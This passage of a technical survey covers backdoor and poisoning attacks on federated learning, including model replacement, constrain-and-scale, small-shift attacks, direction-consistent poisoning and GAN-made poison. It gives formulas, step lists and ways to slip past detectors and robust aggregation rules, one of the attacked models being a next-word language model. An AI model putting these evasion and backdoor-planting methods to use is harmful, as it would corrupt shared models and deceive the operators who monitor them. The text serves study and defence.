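On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients controls a single client, which the server selects about once in ten rounds. A data poisoner with 20% of the clients has an average of two selected per round.

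On the Reddit task, the success rate in the last two rows is 50%. This is high for word prediction, where the model correctly predicts the user's next word at most about 20% of the time. The attacker controlled about eight of the 83,293 clients. The server selects 100 clients at random each round, so it would select one of those eight about once in 100 rounds. The success rate could average 50% over that period only if the backdoor kept working long after the attacker's update.

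The number of clients that data poisoning needs on this task is uncertain. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write in their introduction that a data poisoner needs 400 clients where model replacement needs eight. But 400 is only 0.5% of the 83,293 clients, and 2.5% would be about 2,080. In another version of the paper, they put the number at 4,000. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, they give no number and state only that model replacement "greatly outperforms" poisoning the training data. Depending on the figure, data poisoning needs 50 to 500 times as many clients as model replacement.

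A single update can also carry several backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained one model on ten trigger sentences until it completed each with the attacker's word at least 95% of the time, then scaled and submitted the update. Right after that round, the global model completed every trigger sentence with the attacker's word at least 90% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary text had dropped by less than one percentage point. The extra backdoors required longer training and a larger update, which is easier to notice.

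### How long the backdoors lasted

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the word predictor for 10,000 rounds and inserted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor at different points. Backdoors inserted in very early rounds faded quickly, but those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. By then, honest participants' updates mostly cancelled each other out and hardly disturbed the weights that held the backdoor.

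The timing of the attack depends partly on luck, since a client cannot choose when the server selects it. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) consider model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice than poisoning over many rounds.

Backdoors also faded sooner when honest clients had data similar to the trigger. Honest training seldom changes the weights associated with a rare trigger sentence, so they keep the values the attacker set. Among the image backdoors, the one triggered by green cars worked less well than the one triggered by cars in front of a striped wall. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures, so honest training is more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

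The experiments favoured the attacker because honest clients had no correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) included such examples in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, which earlier work had not done. Repeated training on striped cars labelled "car" directly pushes the model to unlearn the rule that they are birds.

In the single-round experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell after the attack, approaching zero within 100 rounds on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, it fell at first, started to rise again after about 20 rounds and reached nearly 70% by round 100. They treat this recovery as peculiar to the dataset. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen a similar dip and recovery in their image experiments and called it "re-poisoning". The effect disappeared when the attacker trained with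 a lower initial learning rate.

Nguyen and colleagues also let eight independent attackers replace the model one after another, ten rounds apart, each with a different trigger and target class. Each backdoor's success rate reached nearly 100% in the round it was inserted, but the backdoor had almost vanished by the next attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the model's ordinary accuracy ended at 0.5%, the same as random guessing. The last attacker's success rate was still 99.3%, but a broken model that gives every picture the same label can score just as high.

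An attacker who controls several clients can renew a fading backdoor whenever the server selects one of them. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, controlling fewer than 1% of the clients is enough to keep the global model from unlearning it.

### Making the update look normal

A server that can inspect individual updates can easily spot a client that submits 30.5 when others submit about 0.5. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues regard it as part of federated learning's design. They still developed two ways to evade a server that inspects updates.

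The first, constrain-and-scale, makes evasion part of the training objective. The attacker minimises

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano.

L_class is the classification loss on batches that mix ordinary and backdoored examples, so it falls as the model gets better at classifying both. L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector. The attacker balances the two losses with α, a weight between 0 and 1. A lower α makes the model less conspicuous but may weaken the backdoor.

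1. The attacker starts from the global model it has just received.
2. It replaces a fixed number of examples in each batch with backdoored ones and takes a gradient step on the combined loss, lowering the learning rate at scheduled points.
3. It stops as soon as the loss on the backdoored examples falls below a chosen limit, since further training could move the model further away than necessary.
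4. It multiplies the difference from the global model by γ and submits the result.

The method assumes that the attacker knows the detector, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. The penalty applies to the model before scaling, and scaling then multiplies whatever distance from the global model remains. If the detector checks the size of updates, the attacker therefore has to use a smaller scaling factor as well. In one test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues cut the factor to half of n/η.

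The second method, train-and-scale, is simpler and works against detectors that check only the size of an update. The attacker trains the backdoored model without any penalty. If the server rejects updates larger than S, the attacker then sets

γ = S/‖X − G‖,

where ‖X − G‖ is the length of the unscaled update, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The submitted update then has length S exactly. With a limit of 15 and an unscaled length of 0.3, for example, γ is 50. If n/η is 100, one such update moves the global model halfway to X, and two malicious clients in the same round complete the replacement.

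A server could keep the limit S secret, but an attacker could still estimate it. The attacker could submit larger and larger updates from one client until the server bans that client. The attacker could also train several ordinary models locally and measure the lengths of their updates, because a server that does not want to reject many honest clients has to set S near the top of that range.

An attacker can also shrink the update by choosing the right words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the last word of the trigger "pasta from Astoria is" and the word the model should suggest, then measured how large the scaled update had to be for a high success rate, using a scaling factor of 80.

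| Last word of the trigger (uses on Reddit) | Suggested word (uses on Reddit) | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|
| is (8.6 million) | palatable (1,000) | 89.5 |
| is (8.6 million) | delicious (11,000) | 53.3 |
| is (8.6 million) | amazing (1.1 million) | 37.3 |
| looks (250,000) | delicious (11,000) | 45.7 |
| tastes (11,000) | delicious (11,000) | 26.7 |

Making the model suggest a common word requires a smaller change because the model already gives that word a fair probability. A rare trigger also makes the backdoor easier to insert because the model was trained on fewer examples of what normally follows it. Rare triggers last longer too, as the persistence results show, but few users will type them.

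### What the detectors missed

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested several checks that a server could run if it could see individual updates. One, from a defence named Auror, clusters the clients' updates over several rounds and discards the outliers. It relies on the attacker poisoning every round, whereas model replacement may need only one. On non-IID data, it is also likely to discard honest clients whose data is unusual. In the word-prediction task, an attacker controlling five of the 100 clients in a round could divide the scaled update among them, keep each part within the normal size range and still reach 50% success.

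A server can also compare the directions of updates by cosine similarity, as FoolsGold does. A lone attacker did not stand out, because its update was almost at right angles to the honest updates, which were also almost at right angles to one another. Several malicious clients that divided one update equally would stand out, because their updates would point the same way, but they could instead split it into parts at right angles to each other.

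Comparing each submitted model with the previous global model worked better, because scaling changes the angle between the two. The attacker responded by using constrain-and-scale with the loss term L_ano = 1 − cos(L, G), which penalises any difference in direction between the attacker's model and the global one. For the same degree of abnormality, constrain-and-scale had a higher success rate than train-and-scale.

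The server could instead test each submitted model and reject those with low accuracy on ordinary inputs, since heavy scaling can damage a model. With five malicious clients in a round, the attacker needed to scale each update less, and the malicious models kept normal accuracy on word prediction while the backdoor still succeeded. Some backdoor sentences required almost no change to the global model, but others could not reach 100% success while the attacker's model stayed close to it.

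On CIFAR-10, the accuracy check could not separate attackers from honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds without an attacker, starting from a global model with 91% accuracy, and 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The clients trained with a high learning rate on local data that contained the ten classes in very uneven amounts. A server that excluded every model with such low accuracy would have discarded much honest data. The check would have a better chance if clients differed less or the learning rate were lower, so the result may not carry over to other federations.

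### Krum, the median and differential privacy

Krum, which keeps only the update with the closest neighbours, made the backdoor attack easier. In a word-prediction round with 1,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the honest models were scattered in all directions around the global model. A backdoored model very close to the global model had nearer neighbours than most honest ones, so Krum selected it with high probability even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the clients.

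Krum uses the single model it selects as the next global model, so the attacker doesn't need to scale its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that Multi-Krum, which averages several of the models it ranks highest, is similarly vulnerable if the attacker combines scaling with a penalty on distance from the global model. In both cases the backdoor must fit into a model close to the global one, which is easier for some backdoor sentences than for others.

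They accept that the coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, but object that it lowers accuracy. Without any attack, a word predictor trained with the median reached 16.2% accuracy, about a sixth lower than the 19.3% reached with averaging.

Differential privacy limits the attack more directly, because clipping removes the extra length that scaling adds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise together, with 1,000 clients per round. The attacker knew the clipping limit, since the server sends it to every client, and scaled its updates to stay just within that limit. The attack still worked for some backdoor sentences when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in the round. With a limit of 15, the backdoored models for five of the ten sentences exceeded the limit, and the researchers left those sentences out of the results.

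Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did. Even with noise at a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the level in the clipping tests, the backdoor succeeded 25% of the time. Clipping limits low enough or noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

They conclude that differential privacy offers only partial protection, and they consider 5% malicious clients a realistic threat. But 5% of a million phones is 50,000, whereas the unclipped attack needed about eight clients out of 83,293. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one measures success after a single round and the other averages it over 100 rounds. Even so, clipping clearly forces an attacker to control many more clients, and Sun and colleagues made clipping central to their reply.

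## Computing the malicious weights directly (2018 to 2021, and successors)

In model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored model in the ordinary way and then scales it up. In other attacks, the attacker works out which updates the server is likely to accept, then solves an optimisation problem to find the weights that do the most damage within those limits. Some of these attacks plant a chosen error, while others only make the model useless.

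### Scaling only the malicious part

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) study an attacker who controls a single client and wants the global model to misclassify one particular picture, which is unaltered and contains no trigger. In the main experiment, the picture is a Fashion-MNIST sandal that the attacker wants classified as a sneaker. Ten clients with IID shares of the training pictures took part in every round, training a three-layer convolutional network for up to 40 rounds. The same network reaches 91.7% accuracy in centralised training.

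The attacker trains the global model briefly on the sandal with its false label and multiplies the resulting update by ten, because the average gives each client a weight of one tenth. The global model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker reached 0.63 in round 2, 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4, and the model's accuracy on other pictures stayed high. Data poisoning failed in the same setting, even with 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal among the client's training data.

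Bhagoji and colleagues also tried letting the optimiser find the scale by minimising the loss of the model that averaging would produce. This achieved the misclassification in only four of ten rounds. It also took about four times as long as an honest client's training, and a server may drop a client that is always late.

### Passing an accuracy check and a distance check

Bhagoji and colleagues assume a server that runs two checks on each client's update, although standard federated learning does not inspect updates. The accuracy check adds the update to the global model, measures the resulting model's accuracy on validation data, and flags the client if that accuracy is much lower than that of a model built from all the other updates. The distance check computes the Euclidean distance from the client's update to every other update, and flags the client if the smallest and largest of these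 distances are unusual compared with the distances among the other updates.

The simple attack fails both checks. Its submitted model has learned only that a sandal is a sneaker, and its validation accuracy never came within 10% of the global model's. To hide better, the attacker can minimise

b · L_target + L_train + ρ · ‖δ − δ̄‖.

L_target is the loss on the chosen picture with its false label, and L_train is the loss on the client's correctly labelled data. The last term penalises the distance between the attacker's update δ and δ̄, the other clients' average update in the previous round. An attacker that took part in that round can calculate δ̄ from the change in the global model and its own last update. The factor b, set to 10, boosts only the malicious part of the objective, whereas model replacement scales the whole update. With a small distance penalty (ρ = 0.0001), the update passed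 the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

A single sum makes it hard to control how much each goal counts. Alternating minimisation therefore handles the goals in turn.

1. The attacker trains on the chosen picture with the false label and records the change in the weights.
2. It multiplies this change by b and adds it to the weights.
3. From there, it trains on its correctly labelled data with the distance penalty, taking ten steps for each step of malicious training.
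4. It repeats the cycle, ten times in the experiment, and submits the final weights.

The boosted change creates the misclassification, and the longer honest training restores accuracy on other inputs. The submitted models now had nearly the same validation accuracy as the global model, and their distances from the honest updates overlapped with the distances among honest updates. But the attack was slower, with confidence in the false label at 0.17 in round 2, 0.34 in round 3 and 0.88 in round 4, according to a table in the paper, although the text describes the confidence as high from round 2. When the attacker added an estimate of the other clients' next updates to its starting point, the round 3 confidence rose to 0.89.

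On US census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, the simple attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. Alternating minimisation kept accuracy at 84% and reached a confidence of about 0.7.

Robust aggregation did not reliably stop the attacks. Krum uses one update without averaging it with the others, so the attacker needed to scale its update by a factor of only 2. Krum selected the update from alternating minimisation in 26 of 40 rounds. Against the coordinate-wise median, the simple attack worked without any scaling, with confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Alternating minimisation did not work against the median.

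### Does the attacker have to take part in every round?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider this attack much weaker than their own. They describe it as model replacement with a higher learning rate on the malicious examples. For a single gradient step, multiplying the step by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. They argue that a high learning rate causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. The attacker would then have to take part in every round to maintain the misclassification, whereas model replacement needs only one. They recommend lowering the attacker's learning rate instead. They also object that the attack changes the label of only one randomly picked image and does not converge for large networks.

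Bhagoji and colleagues object that model replacement is ineffective until the global model is close to convergence. The earlier timing results partly support this, since backdoors inserted in very early rounds faded quickly.

An experiment in their appendix is relevant to the claim about forgetting. The server drew ten of 100 clients in each of at most 50 rounds, so it would have selected the lone attacker about five times. The misclassification was missing after some rounds with only honest clients, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues would expect, but it was present at the end of training, so the attacker did not need to take part in every round. The experiment does not show how long the misclassification would have lasted if training had continued without the attacker.

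Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked ten images at once, so the objection about single images is only partly right. With ten images, the simple attack reduced the model's overall accuracy, but alternating minimisation avoided this. The researchers did not test large networks.

### Small shifts within the honest spread

Defences such as Krum and the trimmed mean assume that a harmful update must lie far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) challenged this assumption in *A Little Is Enough* with an attack that shifts every weight by a small amount. They studied distributed training on IID data, where honest updates are very similar and an outlier should be easy to find.

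For each weight, the attacker calculates the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the values its own clients would submit after honest training. If the attacker controls enough clients, these estimates also describe the honest clients, whose updates it cannot see. Every malicious client then submits μ + zσ, where z is a small number.

Suppose five honest clients submit 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26 for one weight. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.04. With z = 1, two malicious clients submit 0.24, which is lower than the highest honest value. Baruch and colleagues tested a variant of the trimmed mean that averages only the values nearest to the median, in this case three. The median of all seven values is 0.23, so the server averages 0.23, 0.24 and 0.24 to get 0.237, keeping both malicious values and discarding four of the five honest ones. If the attackers had submitted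 5.0 instead, the server would have averaged 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26 to get 0.23, which is closer to the honest mean.

Krum compares whole vectors, and a malicious vector can be closer to the others overall than an honest one is. If honest weights vary independently around their means, the squared difference between two honest clients averages 2σ² per weight, because both vary. The malicious vector has a fixed offset of zσ from the mean, so its squared difference from an honest client averages (1 + z²)σ², which is also 2σ² when z = 1. But the malicious clients submit identical vectors, so the distances among them are zero. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, Krum adds up the 37 smallest squared distances for each vector and selects the vector with the lowest sum. At z = 1, the sum is about 74σ² per weight for an honest vector and 52σ² for a malicious one, so Krum selects a malicious one. By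 this calculation, the attacker's advantage ends at a z of about 1.36, but Krum also selected the malicious vector in a test with z = 1.5, so real updates do not follow the assumption exactly.

To choose z for the trimmed mean, Baruch and colleagues calculate how many honest clients must lie beyond the malicious value for that value to become the median. With n clients, of which m are malicious, the number is s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m, where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker takes the largest z for which

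Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, s is 2 and z is 1.75. This is too optimistic, because only the 26 honest clients can lie beyond the malicious value, and at 1.75 standard deviations only about one of them would. For two, z has to be about 1.43.

The experiments also exceeded this limit. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the formula allows a z of only 0.6, but Baruch and colleagues used 1.5 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they used a z of 1 with 20% malicious clients, and the attack cut accuracy by 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum, relative to an unattacked 59.6%. Evidently, a malicious value can do harm without being the median, as long as it falls within the range that the server averages.

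Baruch and colleagues also tested Bulyan, a defence that selects candidates by applying Krum repeatedly and then combines them with a trimmed mean. Accuracy under Bulyan fell by 52%. When Krum keeps the malicious vectors and discards honest ones, the attacker's share of the candidates can rise from about a quarter to nearly half. Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%, because it dilutes a small shift. They do not recommend it, since a single large update can still overwrite an averaged model.

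### A backdoor within the same range

Baruch and colleagues saw limited interest in an attack that only prevents training from succeeding, because the server will notice it and respond. They therefore used the same range of small shifts to insert a backdoor. The attacker starts from the estimated honest mean and trains on backdoored examples, with a penalty that grows as a weight approaches and passes the edge of its permitted range. Before submitting, the attacker moves any weight still outside the range to the nearest limit.

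The trigger was a bright square of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper left corner, meant to make the model predict the first class. Twelve of the 51 clients were malicious, and z was only 0.2. The table gives the results in percent.

| Server's rule | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
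| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

Without an attack, accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. An operator would hardly notice the change on MNIST. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell more, by four to eight points, but Baruch and colleagues argue that this would not alarm an operator who is training a model for a new task and does not know what accuracy to expect.

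Averaging protected the model only against very small shifts. In a second MNIST test, the attacker raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in training. Under plain averaging, the attack then succeeded on every marked picture, and the model classified 95.6% of ordinary pictures correctly.

### Pushing against the honest direction

Unlike the backdoor attack, the method that Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, propose is untargeted. An attacker could use it to make a competitor's model unusable. In each round, the attacker maximises

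sᵀ(w − w′).

Here w is the global model the server would compute without an attack, and w′ is the one it computes with the attack. The vector s contains +1 for each weight that would rise in an honest round and −1 for each that would fall. The product adds up how far the attack moves each weight against its honest direction. Maximising the distance from the honest model regardless of direction worked against Krum but did much less damage under the trimmed mean and the median.

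To attack the trimmed mean, all malicious clients submit values above the highest honest one if the weight would fall without the attack, and below the lowest if it would rise. Suppose the weight in the earlier example stood at 0.22 before the round, so the honest mean of 0.20 would lower it. Both malicious clients submit 0.27. Fang and colleagues use the standard trimmed mean, which here drops the two highest and the two lowest values. The server discards both malicious values, but also 0.14 and 0.17, and averages 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26. The weight rises to 0.23 instead of falling to 0.20.

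Any value above 0.26 would give the same result, and Fang and colleagues show that this strategy is optimal. They keep the values close to the honest range only to avoid detection. They use the same values against the median.

Against Krum, the attacker has to create a model that the rule will select. It submits G − λs, where G is the current global model and s contains the sign of each weight's change under honest training. This moves every weight by λ against the direction honest training would move it.

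1. The attacker calculates an upper limit for λ from the distances among the honest models and between those models and G.
2. It simulates Krum. If Krum does not select the malicious model, it halves λ and tries again.
3. Once Krum selects the model, the other malicious clients submit models almost identical to it, so that it has close neighbours.

This procedure requires the honest clients' models. An attacker who cannot see them uses the models its own clients would have produced by training honestly, both to simulate Krum and to guess the directions in s. For the trimmed mean, the attacker submits values three to four standard deviations from the mean of its own clients' models. In one test on MNIST with 100 clients, the attacker guessed the directions of 76% of the weights correctly.

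In the main experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, the data were moderately non-IID, and every client took part in every round. Each robust rule that needed the number of attackers was given the exact number. The table shows the percentage of test images that neural networks misclassified. CH-MNIST consists of microscope images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer.

| Dataset and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
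|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| MNIST, median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 16 | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 10 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 9 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

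Krum did worst in these tests, probably because it relies on a single model each round. Seeing the honest models made surprisingly little difference in most cases, so the attack doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption of full knowledge. However, it becomes effective only when more than 10 to 15% of the clients are malicious.

The results do not contradict the proofs for the trimmed mean and the median, which describe how the error scales with the number of clients and examples but leave out constant factors. Fang and colleagues point out that these constants can matter a great deal in practice.

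They also compared their method with a stronger form of data poisoning, which solves the same two nested problems as the attack on support vector machines. Ten days of computing on one graphics card produced 240 poisoned examples. Spreading these over the malicious clients raised the error under the trimmed mean from 12% to 13% on a reduced version of MNIST. Modifying the weights directly raised it to 27% without access to the honest clients.

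An attacker who does not know the server's rule has to guess. In a test with a simpler classifier, an attack designed for the trimmed mean also raised the error under the median from 13% to 20%, but left the error under Krum at 14%. An attack designed for Krum raised the error under the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%.

Fang and colleagues tested a defence in which the server builds the global model with and without each client's contribution, compares the loss of the two versions on 100 clean examples, and removes the clients that increase the loss most. This reduced the trimmed mean's error from 23% to 12%, the level without an attack, but Krum's error fell only from 72% to 58%. Like FoolsGold, this defence is incompatible with secure aggregation.

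*Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who chooses a specific model in advance, rather than a direction in which to push the global model. The attacker then minimises the distance between the chosen model and the manipulated one, subject to the server's robust rule. The chosen model can in principle contain a backdoor, so the same kind of calculation can be used for targeted attacks.

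### Keeping one direction throughout training

The attack by Fang and colleagues recomputes its direction in every round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that changes from different rounds therefore cancel each other, as when the attacker raises a weight in one round and lowers it in the next. After 100 equal steps in random directions, a weight is typically only about ten steps from its starting point, compared with 100 if every step is in the same direction.

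They measured how many weights changed direction between rounds in attacks on MNIST under the trimmed mean. For the attack by Fang and colleagues, the share was about 10% during most of the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. For MPAF, an attack that pulls the global model toward a random model, the share was always above 35%.

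Their own attack, PoisonedFL, is also untargeted. At the start, the attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each weight and keeps it throughout training. A large movement in almost any random direction ruins a network, so the attacker does not need to know which direction is worst and only has to decide how far to push each weight in each round.

1. From the last change in the global model, the attacker subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last update. The remainder shows roughly how much honest clients change each weight, and the attacker copies these proportions.
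2. It sets the overall size of its update to c times the size of the last global change, with c = 8 at first.
3. It checks whether the global model has followed its signs over the past 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out the malicious updates, each weight would match its sign with a probability of one half.
4. If the matches are too few to rule out chance at the 1% level, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7 to make its updates less conspicuous. It never reduces c below 0.5.

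For a model with a million weights, about 501,200 matches are enough to pass this test if the weights are independent. The global models sent to every client therefore give the attacker feedback on a defence it knows nothing about. The attacker needs only fake clients, without access to honest clients' data or updates. Xie and colleagues say an attacker can run these fake clients on a laptop with software that imitates Android phones.

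In the experiments, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 honest ones, and the server drew a tenth of the clients per round. The tests covered Krum-like rules, the median, the trimmed mean, norm clipping and four other defences. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes from a small clean dataset. FLCert trains several models on different groups of clients and combines their predictions by voting. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and FLAME is another robust aggregation rule. The table shows error rates in percent. In the earlier attack, the attacker had access to all honest updates and knew the server's rule.

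| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Fang attack | MNIST, PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, Fang attack | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 6.0 | 75.3 | 34.8 | 44.4 | 90.0 |
| Median | 4.7 | 8.4 | 86.5 | 34.5 | 52.0 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 5.7 | 88.7 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 5.5 | 90.3 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 4.0 | 88.7 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 88.8 |
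| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.7 | 88.6 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 80.1 |
| FLCert | 3.3 | 4.6 | 88.1 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 90.0 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 4.7 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 90.0 |

With ten classes, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. Norm clipping limits what the attacker can do in one round, but the clipped updates still add up because they all point the same way. FLDetector fails for a related reason, since it classifies clients as honest when their updates are consistent.

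PoisonedFL was weaker on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. FLAME limited the error there to 28.1%, compared with 12.3% without an attack. Under the trimmed mean, the older attack by Fang and colleagues produced an error of 70.0%, higher than PoisonedFL's 53.9%.

Such an attack is easy to notice because it moves the global model unusually far, and a server that tests the model would see the error rise. The server could return to an earlier model, but it could not safely resume training until it had excluded the fake clients or found an aggregation rule that withstands them.

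Xie and colleagues tried to identify the fake clients by checking whether the signs of their updates stayed the same from round to round. The attacker can respond by flipping a small random share of the signs each time, which Xie and colleagues report has only a minor effect on the damage. The fake clients still have to share one set of signs, which could also help identify them. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack on robust rules in which the malicious clients do not collude.

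## Poison data made with generative adversarial networks (2017 to 2026)

An attacker who wants to relabel airplanes as birds needs pictures of airplanes, and on non-IID data a malicious client may have none. From 2017 onward, researchers showed that such a client can generate its own. In every round the client joins, the server sends it a model already trained on other clients' airplane pictures. The attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) against that model and uses the generated pictures as poison. The attacker keeps this GAN private, unlike the jointly trained generators discussed under label flipping, which were themselves the target of an attack.

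### Two networks with opposite goals

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training looks for

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for the average, over real pictures in the first term and over generated ones in the second. Training the discriminator raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it. If D gives a real picture 0.9 and a generated one 0.1, the sum is about −0.21. If the generator improves until D gives its picture 0.8, the sum drops to about −1.71.

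Suppose a picture x has density p(x) among the real pictures and q(x) among the generated ones. Its contribution to the sum is p · log D + q · log(1 − D), which is largest when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

D therefore returns 0.25 for a kind of picture that is three times as common among the generated pictures as among the real ones, and the generator can lower the sum by producing that kind less often. Neither network can improve further once p and q are equal everywhere and D returns 0.5 for every picture, but in practice training often fails to reach that point.

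The generator never needs a real picture. The gradient of D's output shows how changing each pixel would make the picture look more real, and training uses this gradient to adjust the generator's weights. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) compare this to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's description without having seen the face.

### The global model as discriminator

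Training a discriminator normally takes real examples, which the attacker lacks. Hitaj and colleagues instead use the shared classifier as the discriminator, since it has learned from everyone's examples. They designed the attack to reveal private data. They tested it on an older form of collaborative learning, in which participants take turns downloading the shared model, training it and uploading some or all of their changes, and expected it to work equally well on federated learning.

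Suppose the victim holds pictures of class a and the attacker has none. Whenever its turn comes, the attacker does the following.

1. It downloads the current shared model and makes a copy to serve as discriminator.
2. It trains its generator so that the copy assigns the generated pictures to class a.
3. It labels a batch of these pictures as a different class, c, and adds them to its own training data.
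4. It trains its local model on the mixture and uploads the changes.

The false label in step 3 is meant to improve the generator. An ordinary classifier can tell airplanes from ships but has no category for a bad imitation of an airplane, so a generator might produce an unrecognizable picture that the classifier still labels an airplane. Giving the imitations their own label trains the shared model to distinguish them from real airplanes. The victim's training then corresponds to the first term in the GAN objective, and the attacker's to the second. Hitaj and colleagues compared runs with and without the false label while trying to recover the victim's 0s and 3s. The generated digits were much clearer with the false label, after only 50 passes per participant.

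Model inversion, an earlier method, starts from a finished model and follows its gradients back to an input that the model assigns to a given class. In a comparison using a convolutional network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, model inversion produced no clear digits, while a GAN trained alongside the classifier did. Access to the model during training therefore seems to matter.

In the main MNIST test, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9 plus one artificial class. The generator produced digits that resembled the victim's even when both sides exchanged only 10% of the parameters. It started to produce good images once the shared model's accuracy reached 80%.

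Another test used a dataset of 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people's faces. Each of 40 honest participants held the photographs of one person. The attacker held no data, but the generator still reconstructed the victim's face. Hitaj and colleagues describe one reconstruction as "essentially indistinguishable" from the photograph on the victim's phone. But every class in this dataset is a single person, so a typical example of the class is a portrait of that person. On CIFAR-10, where the class "horse" has about 6,000 varied pictures, they claim only that the attacker could tell from the generated images that the class contains animals, probably horses.

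### Why privacy protection does not stop it

Hitaj and colleagues repeated the attack with differential privacy that protects individual training records. The generator still worked with privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter, although the models took longer to converge. At a budget of 0.01, which adds much more noise, the generator failed, but the shared model also learned nothing. Secure aggregation does not stop the attack either, because the attacker needs only the global model, which the server sends out by design.

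They expected user-level differential privacy to protect against their attack, though they did not know how to build a practical system with it. It would help much less against a poisoner, because its noise is meant to hide one person's contribution. The noise can hide Alice's face if only Alice has pictures of it, but when thousands of clients have pictures of airplanes, it cannot hide what airplanes look like without also preventing the model from recognising them.

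Federated averaging is a bigger obstacle. Participants in these experiments took turns, so the attacker's false class entered the shared model undiluted. Averaging over many clients would dilute it and bring the results closer to those of the version without the false label, which gives blurrier pictures. The server also normally fixes the list of classes, so a client could not add an artificial one and would have to put its imitations under an existing label, which is already a label flip.

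### Turning the copies into poison

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets*, adapted the method to damage the model. The attacker poses as an honest client while secretly training a GAN to reproduce typical examples of classes that only other clients hold. Once the generated pictures are good enough, the attacker gives them labels that suit its purpose, trains on them, scales up the resulting update as in model replacement, and submits it. By the definitions used here, this combines data poisoning with model poisoning.

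In the first phase, the attacker behaves like an honest client, so a server that inspects its updates finds nothing wrong. It also reproduces honest clients' data to use as raw material for the poison. In the second phase, a server that checks the size or direction of updates could catch the attacker however realistic its pictures are, because a picture of an airplane labelled "bird" still pushes the model away from the honest clients' answer, and scaling makes the update longer.

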